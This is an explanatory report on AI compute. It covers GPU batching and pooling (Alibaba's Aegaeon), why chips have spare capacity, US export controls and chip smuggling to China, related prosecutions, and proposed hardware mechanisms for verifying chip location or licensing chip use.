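| 1,000 | 33 | 33,000 |

Up to 295 users, a newcomer costs the others nothing. After that, the total cannot rise, so each new user slows everyone else down.

This works only because one reading of the weights serves the whole batch. Two different 30-gigabyte models fit in the chip's memory, but if two users each want a different one, the chip has to read 60 gigabytes to give each user one token. Each user gets only about 56 tokens a second, even though the arithmetic units are still almost idle.

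The figures are theoretical maximums, and they leave out the cache of intermediate results that the chip keeps for every token of each conversation, so in practice the chip gets crowded with fewer users. Suppose the cache takes 0.1 megabytes per token and each conversation is 10,000 tokens long. Each user then needs a gigabyte, so the 50 gigabytes of memory left over from the weights can hold the caches of 50 users. The chip also has to read the cache at every step. Reading all 80 gigabytes takes about 24 milliseconds, which limits each user to about 42 tokens a second. Crowding therefore increases gradually as conversations get longer, and the chip can run out of memory well before it reaches its arithmetic limit.

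The number of users also depends on the period over which they are counted, as with Buchanan's pair of shoes. The limit of 295 applies only to people receiving an answer at the same moment. At 33,000 tokens a second, the chip could produce 2.85 billion tokens a day, enough for 285,000 people at 10,000 tokens each if their requests arrived perfectly evenly. The earlier estimate of 3,400 people per chip is lower because it assumes a model 17 times as large and a more realistic speed.

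### Pooling chips among many models

A provider that offers hundreds of models can't fill a batch for each of them. On Alibaba's cloud, 94% of the 779 models in one sample received 1.35% of the requests but took up 17.7% of about 30,000 GPUs. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Alibaba and Peking University built to reduce this waste.

Keeping several models on each GPU helps only a little. The models' weights averaged 25 gigabytes, so most GPUs had room for two or three. Another option is to load a model when somebody asks for it and replace it once it has finished answering, but this also saves less than one might expect, because answers take a long time. If each of $M$ models receives $\lambda$ requests a second, and each answer takes $T$ seconds, then the average number of models in use is

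$$M(1 - e^{-\lambda T}).$$

Suppose a provider hosts 100 models, each model receives a request every 27 seconds on average, and each answer takes 17 seconds. About 46 models are then busy at any moment. If each busy model needs its own GPU, the provider needs about 46 GPUs to handle fewer than four requests a second.

The Aegaeon system switches a GPU between models in the middle of an answer. The GPU produces some tokens with one model, loads another from the server's ordinary memory, and later returns to the first. The service can hold back a few finished tokens and release them steadily, so the user may not notice the gap. Each switch takes less than a second, and about half are almost instantaneous because the system has loaded the next model in advance.

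In tests on 16 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, Aegaeon served up to seven models per GPU used for writing answers. The targets were a first token within ten seconds and each later token within a tenth of a second. When Xiang and colleagues made both targets five times as strict, Aegaeon lost its advantage over a system that kept two models on each GPU, so this kind of sharing depends on users being willing to wait a little.

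Alibaba then used Aegaeon for 47 models in its commercial service, in what Xiang and colleagues describe as a beta deployment. The number of GPUs fell by 82%, from 1,192 to 213, all of them H20s. Average utilisation rose from between 13% and 34% to 48%, and Xiang and colleagues saw no missed targets or interruptions over 70 hours. Alibaba Cloud (2025) has since said that it uses the core technologies in Model Studio, its platform for AI models.

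Much of the saving probably came from sharing the spare capacity that Alibaba kept for sudden bursts of requests, so it doesn't mean that one GPU now does the work of five busy ones. The service has 28 small models that need one GPU each and 19 large ones that need four each, so one copy of every model would take 104 GPUs. Alibaba previously had more than eleven times that number, and still has twice as many.

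Aegaeon also helps most with unpopular models. If Alibaba saved 82% of the GPUs that serve its rarely used models, it would free about 4,400 of the 30,000, or 15%. That would be valuable to a company that can't freely buy more chips, but it is a one-time gain.

### Why chips have spare capacity

Like Alibaba's, other companies' chips are often underused. Strati and colleagues cite a week-long study of an advertising service at Meta, in which GPU utilisation stayed between 20% and 40%, and a Microsoft study that found utilisation of at most 50% across 400 jobs. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) reports that half of the jobs on one cluster kept the GPUs' arithmetic units less than 5% busy on average, based on measurements taken every tenth of a second. But this counts a five-minute test and a week of training as one job each, so the share of chip time wasted may be smaller.

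Benkler (2004), in *Sharing Nicely*, explains spare capacity in general by noting that some goods are "lumpy", meaning that people can buy them only in fixed amounts. Someone who needs a car only occasionally, for example, has to buy a whole one and leave it parked most of the time. In another of Benkler's examples, a person uses a machine for one hour a week, which leaves it idle for 8,684 hours a year.

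Others can use a chip's idle hours with little loss if use doesn't wear the chip out much. Benkler calls such a good renewable, considers computer processors almost perfectly renewable, and describes renewability as "equivalent to nonrivalry along the time dimension". The equivalence holds only if users don't mind waiting for one another. Two people can share a chip without loss if one needs it in the morning and the other in the afternoon, but not if both need all of it at noon.

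Benkler was mainly interested in ordinary people sharing their possessions for free. More than four million volunteers had lent their computers to SETI@home, which searched radio signals for signs of alien life. A data-centre GPU, which costs tens of thousands of dollars, is closer to his example of a steam engine, a machine so expensive that it needs many users to pay for it. Benkler expected markets to match such machines with enough users to use their full capacity. The rental market for AI chips does this only partly, because many customers rent whole chips and use only a fraction of each.

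Better sharing can raise or lower the number of machines people want. Benkler imagines 20 people who want different amounts of use from a machine. Each machine supplies six units of use and costs as much as four units are worth to a buyer. Without sharing, ten people buy a machine and the rest go without. With a perfect market for spare capacity, people buy 12 machines, because those who wanted only two or three units can now pay for a share. If each machine supplied ten units instead, seven machines would be enough for everyone. Pooling could likewise lead AI companies to want more chips or fewer, depending on how many new users cheaper access attracts.

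### Why frontier training leaves little to share

A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks and leaves almost no capacity for anyone else. A chip running a chatbot has spare computing capacity because each user needs only one new token at a time. In training, the whole text is available from the start, so the chips can process thousands of tokens each time they read the model's weights, and one developer's data fills the whole batch.

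The memory is often full as well. Training a 500-billion-parameter model takes 7 terabytes for weights and running averages, enough to fill the memory of 88 H100s, plus more for intermediate results. *Harvest* (2026) cites a study of a cluster for developing language models in which half of the GPUs used more than 75% of their memory. In a cluster that only ran finished models, average memory use was 43%.

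Sharing would also lose the developer a lot of work, because in most large runs the chips have to wait for the slowest one before they can continue. If a guest slows one chip in a 10,000-chip run by 10%, the other 9,999 slow down too. The developer then loses the work of 1,000 chips, while the guest gains less than one chip's worth.

This is true even though the H100s in the earlier training examples average only 40% of their peak speed. Much of the shortfall comes from saving progress and waiting for slower machines or data from other chips. These gaps are often too short to rent out, and developers already fill some of them with work from the same run, for example by sending one set of results while computing the next. Small experiments and minor changes to a model can share a chip more easily, because they use less memory and a delay affects only a few chips.

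### Rival throughput and shared occupancy

A chip can serve many users at once, but its throughput, the amount of work it can finish in a second, is rival because an operation it performs for one user is not available to another. Hundreds of people can have requests on the same chip without slowing one another down, so occupancy is not rival. A shared chip therefore behaves like a club good until it becomes crowded, which can happen with a single user if that user is doing a frontier training run.

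If a government wants to ration compute, the number of chips a customer uses is a poor measure of what the customer gets. A customer with one seventh of each of 7,000 chips can do roughly as much arithmetic as one with 1,000 whole chips. The first customer could answer about as many questions with a small model, but would struggle to train a large one, because Nvidia's partitions don't support direct connections between GPUs.

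Sharing does not make a chip less excludable, because someone still decides whose work runs on it. According to Nvidia's guide, only an administrator of the machine can turn partitioning on. With batching, the provider's software decides which requests go into each batch, so the provider can leave out one customer's requests and keep serving the other 294. The provider can do this even when the chip isn't crowded and leaving that customer out doesn't speed up service for the others.

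Benkler points out that excluding some people can cost more than excluding everyone, because the owner needs a guard at the gate as well as a fence. An AI service can exclude individual users easily, since each request is usually tied to an account. This is harder when a customer rents a whole chip and serves its own users from it. The provider can cut off all of those users at once, but it may need the customer's help to cut off just one.

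## Withholding chips before sale and seizing them after

A provider can refuse customers only while it has the chips. If a government doesn't trust whoever would hold them, it has to stop the chips from arriving or seize them afterwards. The United States has tried both with China since 2022, and has stopped far more chips than it has seized.

### How a licence withholds a chip

A licence requirement makes it illegal to ship an item without the government's permission. A company that wants to sell restricted chips to a Chinese buyer applies to BIS and describes the chips, the buyer and the intended use. Under a *presumption of denial*, BIS refuses unless the applicant gives it a strong reason not to. Under *case-by-case review*, it starts without a presumption either way.

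BIS never handles the chips, so it relies on the seller to withhold them and on the seller's fear of punishment. Conspiring to break the main export-control law can bring up to 20 years in prison.

Most advanced AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, so a law covering only exports from the United States would miss them. US controls therefore cover chips made with American inputs and technology, as C4ADS (2026) notes. This provision, the foreign direct product rule, covers practically every advanced chip because chipmakers everywhere use American design software and factory equipment. The licence requirement still applies after the first sale, so a Malaysian company that lawfully bought restricted chips needs a licence to resell them to a Chinese company.

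### What changed between 2022 and 2026

| Date | Change in US policy |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS requires licences to sell China chips above certain performance levels, including the A100 and H100 |
| October and November 2023 | BIS lowers the limits and extends the requirement to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule requires licences worldwide, but BIS announces in May that it won't enforce it |
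| April 2025 | BIS requires licences for the H20, then relents in July |
| January 2026 | BIS moves the H200 and similar chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review |
| May 2026 | BIS confirms that the rule on foreign subsidiaries still applies |
| November 2026 | BIS extends licensing to remote access |
| December 2026 | Congress prepares to vote on a ban on Blackwell sales |

Controls generally tightened until 2025. President Trump reversed this trend in December 2025 by announcing that Nvidia could sell H200s to China, and BIS put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026.

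Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets two technical limits. A chip's memory bandwidth must be below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and its total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For the H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100,

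$$1{,}980 \times 8 \approx 15{,}800.$$

The newer B200, a Blackwell chip, comes to about 36,000, so BIS still presumes that it will refuse.

Several of the other conditions make sense only because chips are rival. The seller must show that its Chinese orders won't delay American ones or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American customers. Its exports of a given chip to China can't exceed half of what it has shipped to users in the United States. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could allow up to one million chips, about as much compute as Chinese companies were renting abroad.

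An independent laboratory in the United States must also test samples from every shipment, so a chip made in Taiwan has to cross the Pacific twice to reach a buyer in Shenzhen legally.

The rule also covers rental. The applicant must give BIS a list of the intended remote users who are located in, or whose parent company is located in, China, Russia or six other places. If the buyer rents out the chips, the applicant must verify that nobody will transfer weights trained on them to users not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees. The rule therefore uses the sale of chips to control the weights trained on them, and this control continues after the sale.

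It is also the weakest part of the rule. The seller gets the list from the buyer, who could take on different customers once the chips are running. BIS promises to check the seller's statements by any method it considers appropriate, but it has no power to enter a Chinese data centre. In practice, its main sanction is to refuse the next order.

A Chinese company can have its application for H200s judged case by case if the chips are going to China, but BIS presumes denial if they are going to the company's data centre in Malaysia.

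By early 2026, some sellers doubted that the restriction on subsidiaries still applied. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) explain in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule had moved the restriction to another part of the regulations. On 31 May, BIS said in guidance that the restriction predated the rule and remained in force. A seller needs a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent company is headquartered in China, wherever the buyer is.

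The guidance did little about chips that subsidiaries already had. BIS said that "bona fide" data-centre operators could keep using them until further notice, but it did not define "bona fide". Subsidiaries that had bought early therefore kept their compute, and only new purchases became harder.

### The proposed ban on Blackwell sales

Congress may soon take some of these decisions away from BIS. In July 2026, Senator Jim Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled support for the act and related measures, a move that Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) describes as a significant endorsement.

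The act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, adds that Congress would get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. A companion bill would restrict the machines that make advanced chips, and another would require companies to track the chips' location or keep inventories of them.

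BIS already presumes denial for Blackwell chips, so the ban would change little at first. Its main effect would be to prevent a president from loosening that policy before the ban expired, as happened with the H200, which went from presumed denial to case-by-case review within six weeks of a presidential announcement.

### How many chips get through

Nobody counts smuggled chips at the border, so estimates start from cases that journalists or prosecutors have found. In October 2023, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds of controlled AI chips into China that year, or possibly a few thousand. It expected larger operations to follow.

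CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It modelled two routes, one in which small intermediaries buy modest numbers of chips from resellers, and another in which companies that run real cloud services buy much larger numbers and send some of them on. CNAS then ran the same kind of simulation that ChinaTalk used for rented compute, using ranges for inputs such as the number of intermediaries and the size of an order.

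As a rough check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable, because sellers have an incentive to exaggerate and two may advertise the same chips.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is newer and more thorough. It estimates the same quantity in two ways, from reports of chips leaving lawful supply chains and from reports of chips on sale in China. The alleged diversions from supply chains total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Some of these chips may never have reached China, and many other chips must have got there unnoticed.

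The size of that unseen part matters more than anything else in the estimate. Suppose that the chips in the known cases that really arrived were worth 130,000 H100-equivalents. The total then depends on what share of smuggling becomes public:

| Share that becomes public | Implied total in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million |
| 25% | 520,000 |
| 80% | 160,000 |

Epoch AI's middle assumption is about 25%, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its simulation using this approach gives 530,000. The estimate from the Chinese market, which multiplies the number of sellers by how much each sells, gives 700,000.

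| Estimate | Period | Middle figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024 and Epoch AI based its model of the Chinese market on CNAS's. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, also make up almost 90% of the allegations on Epoch AI's list, and Megaspeed denies diverting any chips to China.

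Trade statistics offer a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Countries' trade figures often disagree for reasons unrelated to smuggling, and not every server contains AI chips. Still, the gap on this route alone is large enough to make the lowest estimates of smuggling hard to believe.

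In 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*). On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls this his first such acknowledgement. Huang maintained that Nvidia had followed the rules, and explained that it sells chips to other companies, which build them into computers (PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026)). Nvidia has usually given up possession of a chip some time before it is diverted.

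If Epoch AI's middle estimate is right, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025 but only about 3% of the world's. Epoch AI puts black-market prices at one and a half to two times the manufacturer's. In one case, about 2,000 chips that would have cost some $50 million sold for $103 million. For buyers with enough money, the controls have raised the price of chips more than they have prevented purchases.

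### Prosecutions and seizures

The Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper in December 2025. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company had pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Prosecutors also charged Benlin Yuan with conspiring to break export-control law and Fanyue Gong with conspiring to smuggle.

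According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, the government seized over $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. The announcement doesn't give the number of chips, but at $25,000 each, a typical price for an H100 in Epoch AI's cases, it can't have been many more than 2,000. Based on the plea agreement, Epoch AI reports that 1,776 of the chips reached China.

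The case of March 2026 is much larger. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* names Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. Each faced three counts, for conspiring to break export-control law, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. Prosecutors say the three sent servers worth about $2.5 billion, many with H200 and B200 chips, to a company in Southeast Asia that passed most of them on to China. Prosecutors haven't accused Super Micro itself (Fortune, 2026).

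Police arrested Liaw and Sun, but Chang was still a fugitive when the Justice Department announced the charges. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026).

The $2.5 billion is the value of everything shipped to the Southeast Asian company. The indictment explicitly states that $510 million of it reached China, all in April and May 2025. Epoch AI reads other passages as implying that at least half reached China, and assumes a figure between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion. Its account mentions that BIS put a hold on further shipments to the company, but doesn't mention any servers being recovered.

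| Case | What went out, according to prosecutors | What the authorities stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper | At least $160 million of chips, including failed attempts | Over $50 million in Nvidia products and cash |
| A case in Florida | 400 A100s | 50 H200s and ten machines with H100s |
| Super Micro servers | $2.5 billion of servers, at least $510 million of them to China | Later shipments, but no servers that Epoch AI mentions |

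The Florida figures come from *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026). If each of the ten machines held eight chips, the authorities in these three cases stopped at most about 2,100 chips. Epoch AI estimates that 466,000 chips reached China in 2024 and 2025, with a range of 211,000 to 1.09 million. Using the central estimate, the authorities stopped at most about one chip for every 200 that got through. Using the ends of the range, they stopped at most about one for every 100 or one for every 500.

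These three cases don't cover every seizure, and other countries have also made arrests. But even ten times as many seized chips would be less than a twentieth of the middle estimate. Once investigators had found the network in Operation Gatekeeper, they may have seized about as many chips as it delivered. The main difficulty seems to be finding such networks early enough.

Money is part of the reason. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made $140 million from three reported cases, while BIS had about $55 million a year for enforcement. Congress has since added $44 million to fight illegal exports, and the Trump administration has asked to double the export-control workforce.

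BIS announced nearly $420 million in semiconductor-related penalties and forfeitures in the year to May 2026, but over four fifths came from Applied Materials and Cadence. Those cases concerned chipmaking equipment and design technology, not AI chips.

Refusing a sale can stop more chips than a seizure. Gerut describes a group accused of ordering 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, of which 600 allegedly needed a licence for China. A company's own compliance checks stopped that sale and the group's attempt to buy another 500 servers. At eight chips per server, the first refusal alone kept back about 4,800 restricted chips, at almost no cost to the government. That is more than twice as many chips as the authorities stopped in all three cases above.

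### Why seizure stops at the border

To seize a chip, officers need a court or government where the chip is located to let them into the building. American officers can search a warehouse in New York, but in Singapore they depend on the local police, who arrested three people in 2025 over servers worth $390 million. That year, the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips it received, and Malaysia's trade minister said a task force would tighten the rules (Fortune (2025)). The United States could threaten to restrict Malaysia's future supply, but it couldn't inspect the shipments without Malaysia's consent.

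China has no reason to help the United States seize chips after they are sold. Selling chips that the United States restricts is not a crime in China, which is why CNAS could find them on open marketplaces there. An American court can order someone to forfeit a chip in Shenzhen, but nobody there has to hand it over. The chips that American authorities did seize were still on their way to China.

The US government can blacklist the new owners of diverted chips, and Nvidia refuses to service or support diverted systems. The lack of support is a real inconvenience in a cluster of thousands of chips, where parts fail regularly, but it doesn't stop the chips from working.

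A smuggled chip is still excludable, but its new owner controls who can use it. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips in roughly the six months to January 2026, and that most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. These buyers, not the United States, decide who uses the chips. If the chips were all H100s in one place, they could hold four copies of the one-terabyte model discussed earlier.

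Because chips are rival goods, smuggling 1,000 of them gives China only 1,000 chips and leaves fewer for other buyers. A control on chips, unlike one on model weights, can therefore let many chips through and still keep most of the compute out of China.

### When China refuses the chips

China has itself also kept Nvidia's chips out. It had imported almost $18 billion of H20s before the United States began requiring licences for them in April 2025. When Washington relented in July, Beijing restricted imports, and Epoch AI reports that sales did not resume. Chinese authorities had also questioned whether Nvidia's chips were secure, apparently in part because of American proposals to track their location. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no "kill switches" or backdoors.

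This differs from the exclusion economists usually have in mind, because the seller wants to sell and the customer may well want to buy. Beijing has other aims, including a home market for Chinese chipmakers. It can also enforce its decisions much more easily than Washington can, since the buyers and their data centres are mostly on its territory.

It is therefore hard to tell how many chips American licensing keeps from China. Faisal reports that by December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and had told investors to expect no revenue from China, but gives no reason for the halt. Nvidia had still earned $2.4 billion there in the previous quarter from less advanced chips. If Chinese companies have few H200s, the reason could be that BIS refused a licence, Beijing discouraged the purchase or Nvidia gave up on the sale.

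Beijing's restrictions could also affect smuggling. Epoch AI found signs that demand for smuggled chips fell when Washington first allowed H20 sales again, presumably because buyers expected a legal alternative. Beijing then removed much of that alternative, and Epoch AI could not tell whether the black market recovered.

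## Disabling a chip from a distance

The Chinese authorities had some reason to ask Nvidia about kill switches. American researchers have designed AI chips that would stop working without regular permission from outside, and one US congressman plans to propose a law based on a similar idea. These chips are still only designs. But Nvidia already has software that estimates where its chips are, and Congress may soon require companies to track the chips they export.

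Researchers use the term *hardware-enabled mechanism* for a function of a chip or its firmware (the basic software stored on the chip) that reports on or limits the chip's use. A chip that reports its location is very different from one that somebody else can switch off, though people debating these mechanisms often treat them as one thing.

| Function | What it does | Could it exclude the holder? | Status in December 2026 |
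|---|---|---|---|
| Location reporting | Shows roughly where a chip is | No | In use on more than 100,000 GPUs |
| Attestation | Proves which chip is answering and what software it runs | No, but others can refuse to send it data | In use at major cloud providers |
| Renewable licence | Lets the chip work until the licence runs out | Yes, if the licensor refuses to renew | Designed |
| Remote switch-off | Stops the chip on command | Yes, if the command arrives | In use on farm machinery, still at the research stage for AI chips |

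In attestation, a chip uses a secret key unique to it to sign a statement about its identity and software, and an outsider can check the signature. A developer could protect its weights by sending them only to chips that prove they are running approved software. A chip that failed the test would still work, and its holder could run any other model on it.

### Finding a chip by timing its replies

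GPS is a poor way to find a chip, because the signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and easy to fake. Most proposals instead time messages over the network. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a method that builds on attestation:

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge and starts a clock.
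2. The chip signs a reply with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature, which shows that the right chip replied.
4. The landmark converts the delay into the greatest distance the chip could be from it.

Nothing travels faster than light in a vacuum, about 300,000 kilometres a second, and the message has to go both ways. If the round trip takes time $t$, the distance is at most

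$$d = \frac{c \, t}{2} = \frac{300{,}000 \times 0.01}{2} = 1{,}500 \text{ kilometres}$$

for a delay of 10 milliseconds. The chip is almost certainly nearer than that. Light in an optical fibre travels at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, which brings the limit down to 1,000 kilometres. Cables also take detours, and the chip needs time to sign.

Suppose a chip is meant to be in Malaysia. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 1,900 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so if the chip replies to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it cannot be in Hainan or anywhere else in mainland China. Ruling out China is harder for a chip in Hanoi, which is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, because a landmark there would need a reply in less than a millisecond. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend dense networks of landmarks near the countries where diversion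 is most likely.

A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. The method can therefore show that a chip is still in Malaysia, but not that it has gone to China.

Estimates of the method's accuracy vary. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports a CSET estimate of about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, gives a figure of about 50 miles (80 kilometres) in *The Chip Security Act*. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, claims only that the method can identify the right country. At the speed of light, each extra 0.1 milliseconds of round-trip time adds 15 kilometres to the possible distance, so a limit of 32 kilometres allows only about 0.2 milliseconds. Reaching that accuracy would require a landmark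 very close to the chip or a good model of the local network's usual delays.

Researchers have tested the method on Nvidia's H100, using servers from Google's cloud as landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald call this prototype "rudimentary". The test is good evidence that an H100 can answer the challenge, but much weaker evidence about accuracy across thousands of data centres. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists accuracy near restricted countries, false alarms and scaling to millions of chips as open questions. False alarms could be the most troublesome. If 1% of chips that were where their owners said they were failed each check, every round of checks on 20 million such chips would produce 200,000 false alarms.

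Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and a network of landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Spread over a million exported chips, which sell for around $25,000 each, the network would cost $2.50 to $12.50 per chip each year.

### What Nvidia's software does

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, an optional monitoring tool for its customers. It now covers more than 100,000 GPUs and uses network delays and other server data to assess whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Those GPUs make up about 0.5% of the world's frontier AI chips.

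On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the Fleet Intelligence tool to combat GPU smuggling (Martin 2026). Voltgrid News adds that Nvidia gave no start date. Faisal notes that the US government could use the tool's results in audits.

The requirement, like Nvidia's refusal to support diverted chips, has little effect on someone who already has smuggled chips and wants nothing more from the company.

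### What a location check can miss

A chip can respond to a landmark only once it is installed and connected to a network. Smugglers often divert chips before then, in transit. Still, if an exporter knows that 1,000 chips should have come online in Kuala Lumpur and none has, it has good reason to ask questions.

A correct location also doesn't reveal who is using the chip. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes the Chip Security Act, points out that a chip in Singapore could be part of Google's cloud or belong to a Chinese shell company. A location check wouldn't identify customers who use the chip remotely either.

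A determined holder might also try to deceive the system. Dorsey argues that a cheat can only add to the delay, which enlarges the area where the chip could be and attracts attention. Avellar and Grunewald are less confident and think a sophisticated adversary may also be able to make a chip look closer than it is. The speed of light in a vacuum is a firm limit, but an estimate based on a network's usual speed can be wrong. The method also assumes that the secret key stays inside the chip and that nobody has compromised the landmark. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore use it as a continuous first check and send inspectors when something looks odd. They think the method is worth having if it makes smuggling more expensive, even if some smugglers evade it.

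In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say the defendants showed inspectors non-working copies of servers that had already gone to China. A copy could pass for a real server, but it couldn't sign a challenge, so adding attestation to inspections would be useful.

Avellar and Grunewald also discuss a method that could work even in an *air-gapped* data centre, one with no connection to outside networks. BIS would choose chips at random by serial number and give the holder 24 to 48 hours to send them to the nearest American embassy or trade office. If a tenth of a large customer's chips had gone missing, a request for 20 would include at least one missing chip about 88% of the time, since $1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$. The disruption would be small, because data centres replace faulty chips anyway. In one study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs, operators replaced about 0.45% a year.

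None of these checks stops a chip from working. They tell a government where to send investigators or whose next order to refuse.

### Licences that run out

In January 2024, two American think tanks proposed building limits into chips. RAND described *offline licensing*, in which each licence allows a certain amount of computing and the holder has to keep renewing it. It also described a *fixed set*, which restricts which other chips a chip can communicate with. A fixed set would make large training runs difficult without excluding the holder from the chip, much like the limit of 128 connected chips that Scher and Thiergart suggest.

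CNAS made its proposals in *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Aarne, Fist and Withers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes these proposals as similar to RAND's, except that users would also have to report data about their processing to the manufacturer.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, argued that licensing might be possible on existing chips within a year. The chip would need to accept only approved firmware, block a return to older versions, and have secure memory that keeps its contents without power. Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 meets all three conditions. But Petrie acknowledged that a firmware lock would be vulnerable to physical attacks on the hardware. It also wouldn't help much with chips already in smugglers' hands, because smugglers have no reason to install the update.

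A year later, Petrie (2025) proposed a stronger version for future chips in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. The design puts thousands of small *security blocks* in each chip, and each one controls a simple but essential function, such as addition or routing data:

1. When the chip powers on, every block has an allowance of zero, and the function it controls doesn't work.
2. Each block generates a random number. The chip's holder sends these numbers to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
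3. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence for those particular numbers and sends it back.
4. Each block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
5. The allowance falls by one with each operation. At zero, the block stops working again.

The random numbers prevent a holder from using an old licence twice. Suppose that a million chips have 1,000 blocks each, and each block gets two licences a day for five years. The authoriser then signs about 3.65 trillion licences. Each random number is 128 bits long, so the chance that a new one matches any earlier one is

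$$\frac{3.65 \times 10^{12}}{2^{128}} \approx 10^{-26}.$$

Petrie's paper gives ten times as many licences from the same assumptions, apparently through an arithmetic slip, but the risk is negligible either way.

The chip stops working unless somebody keeps renewing its permission, much as a train stops unless the driver keeps pressing a pedal. Despite the paper's title, nobody sends the chip an "off" signal, which Petrie expects might never reach a chip in a shielded building without an internet connection. The design would be particularly awkward for smugglers, who have to unplug a chip to move it. Unplugging the chip resets its allowance to zero, so it would arrive unable to work.

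Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Petrie wants so many blocks because a holder would have to defeat most of them without damaging the chip. The aim is to stop unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, so it would be acceptable for an expert laboratory to unlock a few.

One weakness of this design, Ansari points out, is that the blocks are spread across the chip with no single tamper-proof boundary around them. An alternative called FlexHEG puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip, where it monitors the chip's instructions and data transfers. Scher and Thiergart mention a version that would make the chip destroy itself if someone tampered with it. For location checks, they estimate one to two years to develop the hardware and another year to produce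 it and fit it to existing chips. That would be a big advantage over Petrie's blocks, which have to be part of a new chip, but somebody would still need physical access to each existing chip.

The length of the licence determines how much computing a holder can still do after the authoriser refuses to renew it. The table compares the remaining compute of a holder with 10,000 H100s to the GPT-4-scale training run from earlier, assuming the holder renewed its licence just before the refusal.

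| Licence length | Remaining compute | Share of the training run |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 27 chip-years | 1% |
| One week | 192 chip-years | 8% |
| 30 days | 822 chip-years | 33% |
| 90 days | 2,466 chip-years | Nearly all |

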